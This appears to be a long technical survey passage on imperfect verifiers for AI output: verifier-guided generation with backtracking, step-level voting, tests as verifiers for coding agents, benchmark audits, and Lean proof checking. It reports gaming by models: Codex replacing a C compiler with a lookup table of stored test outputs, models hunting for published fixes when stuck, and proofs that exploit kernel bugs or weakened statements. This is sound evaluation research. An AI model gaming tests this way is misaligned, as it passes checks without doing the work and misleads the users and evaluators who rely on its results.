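Process verifiers can fail in a way that final checks cannot, because the search consults them at every step and their errors can accumulate. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, analyse this for verifiers that estimate the chance of eventual success. In the simplest form of guided generation, the system picks each next step with probability proportional to

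**generator's probability of the step × verifier's score after the step**

If the scores are exact, this produces the generator's correct outputs in their original proportions, which is the target distribution. It never has to discard a finished output.

Suppose a generator writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, each equally likely, and a string is correct if it contains no *c*. A partial string with no *c* and *h* letters still to write has a (2/3)^*h* chance of being correct when finished. Suppose the verifier gives exactly this score, except that it scores every partial string ending in *a* 10% too high. Guided generation then picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

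| Length | Average number of a's, target | Average number of a's, guided | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 |

The last column gives the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same output. For a relative error ε, this distance grows roughly as ε√H, where H is the length, until it nears 1. The guided strings are all correct, but at length 10,000 they are almost entirely different from the ones the target would produce.

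Quality can suffer too. In a second example, each step is 0 or 1 and ones earn more reward, so the target picks 1 about 73% of the time. The verifier's scores are accurate but arrive one step late, after the system has committed to its choice. When the system compares 0 with 1, both get the same score, so it picks each half the time, as if there were no verifier.

### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues fix both problems by letting the system delete steps. Their algorithm, VGB, works as follows:

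1. Start with an empty output.
2. With probability one half, do nothing this turn. (The proof needs these pauses.)
3. Otherwise, give each possible next step the same weight as in guided generation, and give deleting the last step a weight equal to the verifier's score for the current partial output. Choose among these moves in proportion to their weights.
4. After a fixed number of turns, return the output if it is complete. If not, start again.

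In the letter example, when the system moves from a partial string ending in b, it adds an a 27% of the time, adds a b 24% of the time and deletes the b 49% of the time. If the string ends in an a that the verifier overrates, the chance of deletion rises to 51%. The verifier's error raises the weights of adding and deleting that a by the same factor, so these effects cancel in the long run. A complete output can only stay or lose its last step, and its weight depends on the exact final check. Complete outputs therefore appear in the right proportions, even though partial ones do not.

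The main theorem makes two assumptions. The final check must be exact, and the verifier's score for every partial output must be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, VGB then comes within distance δ of the target after

**H²(1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ) turns**

The permitted error ε can stay the same as the output gets longer. A run may end on an incomplete output, and restarts raise the total to about H³ steps, or H² with a refinement. This is considerably more than the H steps of ordinary generation, but drawing whole strings of 100 letters until one has no c would take about 4 × 10^17 attempts.

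The assumption about the verifier is demanding because it concerns relative error. If the true chance of success is one in a million, a score of zero is off by only a millionth in absolute terms, but it violates the assumption and stops the search from entering that branch. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a bound on absolute error is not enough for any efficient algorithm. A second theorem requires only that the relative error be small on average over the target's partial outputs, and it does not require the exact final check. However, it guarantees only that VGB gives most of the target's typical outputs a reasonable share of their proper probability, and its bound on running time grows as H⁵.

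The experiments are small. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model writing Python test cases, VGB matched the target's mix of lengths better than guided generation did, but it was no better on the types of object or the number of distinct tests. The tested version stops at the first complete output, which saves time but can bias the results, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the method to image generation and planning, and notes that verifier errors can slow it down even when they do not change the target.

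VGB also assumes that deleting a step restores the earlier state exactly. This is true of text that nobody has acted on, but an agent that has sent an email or dropped a database cannot undo that by deleting the step.

### Error control by agreement

Another approach accepts a step when repeated samples agree, without using a process verifier. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, makes a separate model call for each move, which receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the new position.

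For each move, MAKER keeps sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other. If a single sample is right with probability q, and in the worst case all wrong samples agree with each other, the chosen answer is right with probability

**q^k/(q^k + (1 − q)^k)**

Voting raises the odds of a correct step to the power k. With q = 0.99 and k = 2, the odds rise from 99 to 1 to 9,801 to 1. That is just enough to get 1,000 steps right 90% of the time, and it takes about two samples per step. For the million-step puzzle, k = 3 would give a 34% chance of a perfect run and k = 4 a 99% chance. The required k grows logarithmically with the number of steps.

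The run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model whose error rate was low enough for k = 3, and finished without a mistake. The formula assumes independent errors, but the errors were not fully independent. One move needed 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. MAKER also discarded very long or badly formatted answers, because these often came from confused reasoning. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. As with any majority vote, extra votes do not help on a move where the most common answer is wrong, and one such move prevents an error-free run.

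### Why the puzzle may be a special case

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Every position has one right move under the given strategy, so correct samples match exactly. A short description of the position contains everything the next call needs. The researchers could also measure q in advance, because a simple program gives the correct answer at every step.

In open-ended work, two good samples may propose different designs or write the same function differently, so exact matching would split the vote between them. A model could judge whether two answers are equivalent, but it would also make errors. VGB can handle many valid answers, but it needs reliable scores.

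The steps must also be small. If each call handles m moves and its whole answer must match, the expected cost grows by a factor of 1/q^(m−1). With q = 0.99, this factor is about 2.7 for blocks of 100 moves and about 23,000 for blocks of 1,000.

Most importantly, the prompt contained the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution, not the insight needed to find a plan, and they leave open whether important problems can be broken into steps this small. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the system chose its own subtasks, but multiplication also has a single right answer. In the agent runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, 46% of first mistakes were reasoning or planning errors, and voting on the individual steps of a bad plan would not correct them.

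## Tests as verifiers for coding agents

Coding agents usually check their work with tests. If a program is deterministic, a passing test shows that the program gives the expected result for one input in one environment.

Even this limited conclusion holds only if the expected result is correct and the test software works. In their review of patch correctness, Wu and colleagues describe an audit, UTBoost, which fixed the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs. The fix changed the verdict on 64 patches for SWE-bench Lite and 79 for SWE-bench Verified, although the tests stayed the same.

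For a fixed set of candidates, adding a test can only turn acceptances into rejections, so neither T nor F can rise. The precision ceiling rises only if F falls by a larger factor than T. In the running example, p = 0.2, T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, which gives a ceiling of 69%. If a new test rejects half of the wrong candidates that used to pass and a tenth of the correct ones, the ceiling rises to 80%. A test that requires a particular function name might instead reject half of the correct candidates and only a third of the wrong ones, which would lower the ceiling to 63%.

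### Who writes the tests

An agent may work with tests from the project's developers, tests it writes itself, or both. Benchmarks then grade the result with hidden tests. Each of these three kinds of test has its own typical errors.

| Tests | Why wrong code passes | Why correct code fails |
|---|---|---|
| The developers' existing tests | They predate the task and may not exercise the new behaviour | They may enforce behaviour that the task asks to change |
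| The agent's own tests | They may share the agent's misreading of the task | They may require details that the agent merely assumed |
| Hidden grading tests | They may cover only part of the request | They may require names or behaviour that the request never mentions |

PatchDiff, another audit in the review by Wu and colleagues, examined 877 patches that had passed the grading tests of SWE-bench Verified. Running all of the developers' tests showed that 68 of the patches were wrong. The audit also searched for inputs on which a patch and the reference fix behaved differently, and found them for 260 patches, 215 of which the developers' tests had not caught. Such a difference does not prove that a patch is wrong. The auditors inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51.

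Generated tests can make a repair loop look more successful than it is. Wu and colleagues had models revise their patches against generated tests on 449 tasks from TDD-Bench Verified, then graded the results with hidden tests.

| Model | Passed generated tests at first | Of these, failed hidden tests | Passed generated tests after revision | Of these, failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (22%) | 251 | 64 (25%) |
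| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33%) | 198 | 71 (36%) |

Revision added 22 accepted patches for each model, but the number that also passed the hidden tests rose by only eight for Claude and nine for GPT-4o. Both models are old by 2026 standards, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

Researchers often judge a generated test by whether it fails on the original code and passes on the reference fix. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) also runs the tests on pools of correct and incorrect patches. According to Wu and colleagues, the best configuration met the usual standard on 59% of tasks but classified every sampled patch correctly on only 9%. The second criterion is strict, since one wrong verdict fails the whole task. The benchmark also labels patches as correct or incorrect using the official tests, which contain errors.

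### What audits of benchmark tests found

SWE-bench grades a patch with two sets of hidden tests. Some fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others pass before the change and should still pass after it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how these tests can reject correct code. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so any solution without a function of that name fails before the tests start. In another, the tests cover three bugs, but the task description mentions only one.

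The audit covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. The sample was not representative, but the faulty tasks alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. Some models passed faulty tasks because they had memorized the published fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted.

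OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, and later audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Investigator agents ran the code and tests, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Some tests are too strict, some prompts omit requirements or mislead the model, and some tests have weak coverage and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers found weak coverage in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%, so automated audits may underestimate false accepts.

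The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had by then reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised version, repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. Frontier systems solve almost every task in the new version.

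In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for false accepts in SWE-bench Verified. Their system writes tests for code that the original tests miss, then creates plausible but wrong patches and adds tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed (about one in five), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Yu and colleagues describe the rejected patches as wrong, but some may be valid alternatives. Before the main evaluation, they found tests tied to details of the reference patch in 53 of the 500 tasks and had to revise or remove those tests.

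An audit of tests is more convincing if it includes code that a test wrongly accepts or rejects. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) requires this in an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used for training. When a model flags a test as possibly too strict, an agent must write an alternative fix that follows the task description but fails the test. The failure proves that the test rejects the alternative, but a model still judges whether the alternative is reasonable.

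### SpecBench: features that work only separately

SWE-bench tasks involve changing an existing project, whereas *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to build whole programs. The reference solutions for its 30 tasks range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. Each agent receives a written specification, starter code and a visible test suite that mostly checks one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine the features. For an SQL database, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test may require both in one query.

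The study compared three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. It ran each agent under three search methods. Linear repeatedly revises the latest version. Autoresearch also revises one version at a time but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE explores several branches and extends the most promising version.

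Nearly every combination of agent and search method scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's hidden score was 43 to 48 percentage points below its visible score with all three methods. Codex did best on the hidden tests with AIDE, whereas OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE, so no search method was reliably better. Weaker models scored about as high as stronger ones on the visible tests but lower on the hidden tests.

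The gap also tended to be larger for larger programs. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, and found that it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference solution's length. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. But program length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

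Fewer tests per line of code and harder languages, rather than length itself, could explain part of the trend. The shortest group of tasks has an average of 53 visible tests and the longest has 54, although the longest programs have about nine times as much code. Seven of the nine shortest tasks use Python, while all the longest use C or Go.

The typical gap for Codex and Claude Code grew in the later steps of the search, and the largest gaps persisted throughout. An earlier version of the study measured the gap on 43 tasks from KernelBench, in which agents speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the small program alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 points after 100 steps.

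In the most extreme case in SpecBench, Codex wrote a lookup table in place of a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Given an input, the fake compiler looked it up in the table and produced a program that printed the stored output. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE chose the lookup table because its visible score was higher.

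### Cheating or unfinished work

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between scores on the visible and hidden tests the "reward hacking gap". They argue that the hidden tests require nothing beyond the written specification, so a genuine solution should pass both suites. But a program can also fail the hidden tests because the agent tried to build it properly and did not succeed.

Zhao and colleagues' inspection suggests that programs usually pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones because their features work separately but fail together. Deliberate exploits were rare, and many more programs had this problem. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not find columns created by a join. They acknowledge that this failure was not deliberate.

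Zhao and colleagues also ran SpecBench on Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 had already written under human supervision, using GCC's test suite. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid C programs that the compiler should have rejected, and GCC's suite did not check whether it did. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but "incomplete" seems a better description. A gap of zero between the two scores can be equally misleading, since a program that fails every test also has no gap.

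The gap is better understood as how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality. A broken database is the same problem for the user whatever caused it, but the remedy depends on the cause. Hiding the tests from the agent could prevent it from passing them with a lookup table, but would not help it make joins and grouping work together.

Showing the agent tests of combined features can narrow the gap, though the results were mixed. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra tests help when an agent can do the work but lacks the right feedback, and can widen the gap when the features are too hard for it to combine.

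### When agents write the verifiers

A good verifier has to accept every valid solution, not just the one its author had in mind. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could write such verifiers for 222 tasks. In 47 of these, the verifier had to judge changes to software. The others involved tool calls or changes to the state of a simulated environment, such as a shop's order system.

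1. The agent receives the task's instructions and environment, but no reference solution.
2. It writes a program that returns pass or fail for any proposed solution. It can test this program on examples of its own.
3. The researchers run the finished verifier on hidden cases, of which there are 4,993 across all tasks.

The 1,566 valid cases include the reference solutions, versions with harmless formatting changes, and alternative solutions. The 3,427 invalid cases include unfinished work, subtle mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the verifier. The researchers checked the benchmarks' original verifiers and excluded 45 of the initial 267 tasks because of faults. In 35 of these, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

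All 19 models wrote verifiers that rejected invalid solutions more reliably than they accepted valid ones. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted 21–70% of valid solutions and rejected 79–96% of invalid ones. The table shows results for the software tasks alone.

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 79.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.3% | 97.5% |
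| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.5% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 93.6% |
| Average of 19 models | 40.2% | 90.6% |

Averages don't show how errors are distributed across verifiers, even when the best rates look good enough for rejection sampling. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected every case they were given, valid or not, and caused more than 93% of all false rejections. Verifiers written by agents evidently often reject every correct solution, which Stroebl and colleagues doubted was common for ordinary tests.

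Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers to find out why the agents' own tests had missed the errors. In eight cases, the agent tested the verifier only on solutions that happened to satisfy the verifier's mistaken assumptions. For example, one verifier for Django, a web framework, rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`, although the task allowed this. All four valid patches changed such a file, so the verifier rejected them. The agent's own example changed a different file, so the verifier accepted it. Testing more valid patches that left `__init__.py` files unchanged would not have revealed the mistake. Invalid patches would not have helped either, because the verifier could reject them for the wrong reason.

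In the other eight cases, the agent never got a valid example to pass but submitted the verifier anyway. One verifier, for a credit-card task, had a list of permitted tools that omitted a harmless query used in valid solutions. The agent ran out of test executions, acknowledged that it had not finished checking, and submitted the verifier, which rejected all nine valid solutions.

Having GPT-6 Astra reason more, by raising its effort setting, did not solve the problem. The combined score rose by 0.5 points with one agent framework and fell by 1.3 with another, on a scale where random verdicts score 0 and perfect ones 100. At high effort, the agent used up its allowance of test executions much more often. Yin and colleagues suggest reserving some of this allowance for the final verifier and testing that verifier on a variety of valid solutions, but they have not measured whether this helps.

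The results for invalid solutions may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers constructed those cases in advance, and a strong generator's real mistakes may be subtler.

### Searching for an existing answer

An agent can also pass tests by finding someone else's solution. Many benchmark tasks come from public projects that have already fixed the problem, so a careless setup may leave the fix in the agent's environment.

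Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects. He blocked network access and removed later versions of the code, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model still looked for one on some tasks, and more models tended to do so on harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, was the exception, and Gui attributes its only flagged activity to ordinary work on a build problem.

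These results show how models behaved when they got stuck, but they don't measure how often such searches succeed. Some of the behaviour is also hard to classify, since a programmer may have good reasons to inspect installed software. Gui suspects that models learned the habit in training environments where tests provided the reward and the answer was available, but the experiment did not test this.

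A copied fix may be correct, so better tests might not reject it. Copying still makes the benchmark less informative, because a user's new problem usually has no published fix.

### Combining tests with a learned scorer

Generated tests are more useful when combined with a verifier that makes different mistakes. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) compared two ways of choosing among 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified: running generated tests meant to reproduce the reported bug, and using a trained model to score the record of the agent's work without running the code.

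Selecting candidates by tests solved 43.7% of the tasks, and selecting them by the trained scorer solved 42.8%. Using both solved 51.0%, which is 7.3 percentage points more than tests alone. The candidates were the same, so the gain came entirely from better selection. Some of these successes may be incorrect solutions that passed the benchmark's own tests.

### Which remedies have evidence

Held-out tests are the best-supported way to detect false accepts. In the SpecBench compiler run, the lookup table passed none of them, while the real compiler passed 43%. Using these results to choose the final version would have avoided selecting the lookup table. However, once an agent revises its program in response to the results, the tests are no longer held out, and a developer needs new ones to check the revised version.

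Property-based tests generate many inputs and check that every output follows a set of rules. For the function that returns the common elements of two lists, the rules could be that the output is sorted, contains no repeats and includes only elements found in both lists. An empty output would satisfy all three, so the tests also need a rule that no common element is missing. With these rules, the tests would reject the faulty function from the opening example as soon as they ran it on an input such as [6, 8, 1].

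The evidence for this approach is less direct. Opad judges program repairs by checking that the patched program does not crash or misuse memory, which requires no expected output. According to Wu and colleagues, it rejected 321 of 427 patches that researchers had labelled as overfitted to their tests. Rejecting bad patches helps only if the generator can then find a good one, and adding Opad to an automatic repair system led to only one more correctly fixed bug.

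Isolation protects the tests and prevents some kinds of cheating. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* runs the final grading in a clean container, a fresh copy of the software environment, so changes the agent made outside its patch have no effect. This does not catch a forgery inside the patch, such as a fake version of a missing library, or a fix the model memorized during training. Hiding test inputs would also make a lookup table much harder to build, but it would remove error messages that are useful to agents that aren't cheating.

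Developers can also test the verifier before relying on it. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) requires each grader to give full marks to the reference solution and none to the unchanged project. Nearly half of the benchmark's 100 tasks also include alternative, lazy and adversarial patches that the grader must classify correctly. These checks would expose a verifier that rejects everything, but they cannot cover every valid solution.

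Asking an agent to review its own work for cheating is less dependable. In the earlier experiments by Zhao and colleagues, when agents did this after each visible improvement, the share of runs with a visible improvement but no real one fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems.

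## Proof checkers and the correctness of the specification

Tests check a program on particular inputs, while a mathematical proof can cover every input. A proof assistant can check such a proof automatically. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, is a programming language in which people or models write both a statement and its proof.

### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type. Here is a small theorem:

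```lean
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states that if A and B both hold, then B and A both hold. The second line proves this by taking a proof h of "A and B", which is a pair, and returning its two parts in the opposite order. If a model writes ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ instead, it supplies a proof of A where the statement requires a proof of B, and Lean reports a type mismatch.

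People and models don't write long proofs this way. They use tactics, small programs that build the expression for them. A minimal core, the kernel, then checks the finished expression. As Lean's reference manual explains, a bug in a tactic therefore cannot make a false theorem pass. The same is true of a language model's mistakes, because the kernel checks only the expression, not how it was produced.

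A correct kernel has a false-accept rate F of zero for the formal statement, so the precision ceiling is 100% however rarely the generator succeeds. Errors also don't compound in longer proofs. A proof with 1,000 lemmas is as certain as one with ten, because the kernel checks every lemma.

Proof checkers make it possible to use searches that no person could review. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents working at once proved that, under the equations of fluid flow, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unbounded speed in a finite time. They found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, but nobody has to read these to trust the theorem.

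### Rejected proofs cost only computation

A proof assistant also rejects a lot of sound mathematics. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates research proofs in theoretical computer science into Lean. In one case, the agent had found the theorem it needed but could not apply it, because Lean treated two matrices as different types even though the expressions for their sizes were equal. The agent had to prove the sizes equal and convert one matrix to the other's type. In another case, rewriting a large nested sum timed out, so the agent split the calculation into separate lemmas.

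Such rejections lower the true-accept rate T but leave F at zero. If a time limit cuts off half of the valid proofs, the loop needs twice as many attempts on average, but whatever it accepts is still proved.

For the same reason, a system can safely look for a proof and a disproof at once. OpenAI assigned some groups of agents to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. A group that tries to prove something false wastes computation, but the kernel will not accept its proof.

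The search may never succeed, though, because the statement may be false, unprovable from the axioms or too hard for the generator. A long run of failures does not show which. The 4/δ theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that every attempt has a fixed chance of success.

### What still has to be trusted

Lean's guide to validating proofs describes four checks, each stricter than the last. It separates honest mistakes from attempts to mislead and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group.

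| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem |
| List of axioms | Reveals gaps and extra assumptions in anything the theorem depends on |
| lean4checker | Catches code that adds theorems without sending them through the kernel |
| Comparator | Builds the proof in isolation and confirms that it proves the statement in a separate, trusted file |

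The list of axioms matters because Lean accepts unfinished proofs. A writer can put the word `sorry` in place of any missing proof, and Lean treats the gap as an axiom. A finished proof normally relies on at most three standard axioms.

Some projects add axioms on purpose. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes Theo, a system that translates whole papers into Lean and can take results from earlier papers as axioms. Theo formalized the main theorems of seven papers, two of them without extra axioms. The proofs for the other five depend on the borrowed results being true and correctly translated. On the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) advises that every added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

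After all four checks, a user still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, Comparator and its isolated environment, and the statement. In July 2026, the kernel turned out to have two serious bugs. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was fixed on 22 July (Lean, 2026). This bug did not affect Comparator.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction three days later, and that the developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

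Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that the false proof also passed nanoda, an independently written kernel. According to Lean's release notes, Kumar had exploited a different bug in nanoda. A second kernel protects well against accidents, since a mistake is unlikely to trigger two unrelated bugs. It protects less well against a proof written to exploit both, and a model that searches hard for anything the checker will accept may come closer to that case. Lean's *Comparator* can now run nanoda alongside the standard kernel.

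### From an open problem to an accepted proof

In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) used two agents to settle a question that the mathematician D. D. Anderson asked in 2014. The question concerns rings, which are systems of number-like objects that can be added and multiplied, and ideals, which are certain subsets of a ring, such as the even numbers among the integers. Apart from the ring itself, a local ring has a single largest ideal, m.

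Take any shrinking sequence of ideals A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃ and so on. A local ring is quasi-complete if, for every k, the sequence eventually lies inside

**(the part common to all the ideals) + m^k**

It is weakly quasi-complete if this holds for sequences whose intersection is zero. Anderson asked whether the weak property implies the full one for Noetherian rings, in which finitely many elements generate each ideal.

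The first agent, Rethlas, looked for both a proof and a counterexample. It tried several plans, two of which failed. It found a technical theorem from 2006 that let it construct a counterexample, so the answer to Anderson's question is no. This took about 45 minutes. A second model checked the informal proof in ordinary language and accepted it, although the proof still left out some details.

The second agent, Archon, wrote the definitions and the theorem in Lean. It split the proof into files and marked each missing part with `sorry`.

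The counterexample requires building a ring through an infinite sequence of stages. Archon first used Zorn's lemma, a standard tool for proving that a maximal object exists. It also assumed the continuum hypothesis (that any infinite set smaller than the set of real numbers is countable), which cannot be proved from the usual axioms. Later steps of the proof failed because they needed more control over the stages than Zorn's lemma provides.

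The failures appeared far from their cause, so fixing the failing lines would not have helped. Archon traced the failures to the construction and rewrote it over several sessions as an explicit stage-by-stage definition. It also filled gaps in the informal argument. One lemma relied on a theory missing from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, so Archon found a different proof.

The project compiled without errors, and Comparator confirmed that it proved the intended formal statement using only the standard axioms. The code was 19,448 lines long and took about 80 hours to produce. Ju and colleagues estimate that the same work would take an expert several months. People reviewed the formal statement and downloaded papers that the agent could not access, but gave no mathematical help.

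Archon did need a hint on another research problem. It spent a long time trying to prove a fact about the roots of a polynomial with methods that Mathlib did not support. A supervisor wrote "Use Vieta's formulas", and it finished that step within an hour. The whole proof took about 50 hours and cost $1,200.

### When the proved statement is the wrong one

One of the theorems that Chen and colleagues verified concerns random logical formulas with n variables. It says that the variance of a certain quantity grows no faster than in proportion to n. The first line below expresses this, in simplified notation. The second differs only in word order:

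```lean
∃ C > 0, ∀ n ≥ 3, variance n ≤ C * n
∀ n ≥ 3, ∃ C > 0, variance n ≤ C * n
```

The first line requires a single constant C that works for every n. The second lets C depend on n, so it is true of any finite variance, however fast it grows, and can be proved by choosing C larger than the variance divided by n. The kernel would accept a proof of either statement, though the first, which is the real theorem, took 108 auxiliary lemmas to prove.

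A missing condition can have the same effect. The formal version of Anderson's problem says that there is a Noetherian local ring with the weak property but not the full one. If a translator left out the word "Noetherian", an easier, non-Noetherian example might prove the statement without answering Anderson's question. Assumptions can also contradict each other, which makes any conclusion provable. Rute mentions placing such assumptions before a theorem as a simple way for an AI-written proof to look convincing.

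A correctly translated theorem can also be narrower than its headline description. Chen and colleagues list "Uniform Matrix Hitting Points in Every Positive Characteristic" among the problems their agent completed, but they explain that the theorem it verified is a companion result covering only number systems of characteristic zero. The mathematical core was already in OpenAI's Lean library, and the agent's main task was to connect it to the target statement. Similarly, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. The theorem addresses one of the official versions of the prize problem, but it does not show that a fluid can break down without such a force.

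### Checking that a translation is faithful

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches one in ordinary language, so many systems ask language models to judge this. Theo makes four comparisons for each statement, using two models:

1. It removes the comments from the Lean code, since these describe what the generator meant to write.
2. In two comparisons, a model translates the code back into ordinary language and compares the result with the original. This is called back-translation.
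3. In the other two, a model compares the code with the original directly.
4. A final judge reviews any differences. A single confirmed error is enough to reject the statement.

Back-translation prevents the translator from reading the intended meaning into the code, but it can lose the detail that matters. A model might translate the second variance statement as "for n ≥ 3, the variance is at most Cn for some constant C", which many readers would take to mean the first statement. The final judge can also dismiss a real error as a false alarm.

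New definitions need checking too, because a mistake in one affects every theorem that uses it. As a kind of unit test, Theo lists well-known facts that should hold for each new concept and tries to prove them from its definition. If a proof fails, the definition may be wrong, or the fact may be hard to prove. If every proof succeeds, the definition has the tested properties but could still be wrong in some other way.

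Chen and colleagues measured how often formal statements compile but don't faithfully translate the original theorems. They had their system translate 143 theorems from recent computer science papers and used another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge the translations.

| Underlying model | Compiled | Compiled and judged faithful | Same measure, using Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 97.2% | 57.3% | 40.6% |
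| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.3% | 61.5% | 29.4% |

Even with the better system, at least a third of the statements that Lean accepted failed the judge's review. The judge also makes mistakes, so the share of statements that are correct can differ considerably from the share it accepts. With DeepSeek, it accepted 62% of the statements that compiled. The table uses the acceptance formula A = F + (T − F)Q from the discussion of repair to show what this would mean under two invented sets of error rates.

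| Judge's T | Judge's F | Statements really faithful | Accepted statements that are unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 65% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 53% | 23% |

Both rows have the same reported score, so a developer needs some expert-labelled statements to tell the rows apart. *Beyond Compilation*, an evaluation method from Chen and colleagues, requires two model judges to agree and tests this rule against human review.

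When a trusted formal version of a theorem already exists, a program can try to prove that the new statement is equivalent to it. A proof is conclusive, but the search may run out of time even when the two statements are equivalent. Chen and colleagues used a model judge instead because such timeouts were likely with theorems as hard as theirs. New research usually has no trusted version to compare with.

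Human review remains practical because statements are much shorter than proofs. Ju and colleagues put the definitions and main theorem for Anderson's problem in a file of about 30 lines, so a reviewer could ignore the other 19,000. For two other research problems, they spent about five minutes on each statement and its key definitions. The reviewer must still know the subject well enough to notice a missing condition. The statement must also stay the same after review. Theo restores the original wording before it checks a proof, in case the prover has made the theorem easier.

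### Contracts for programs

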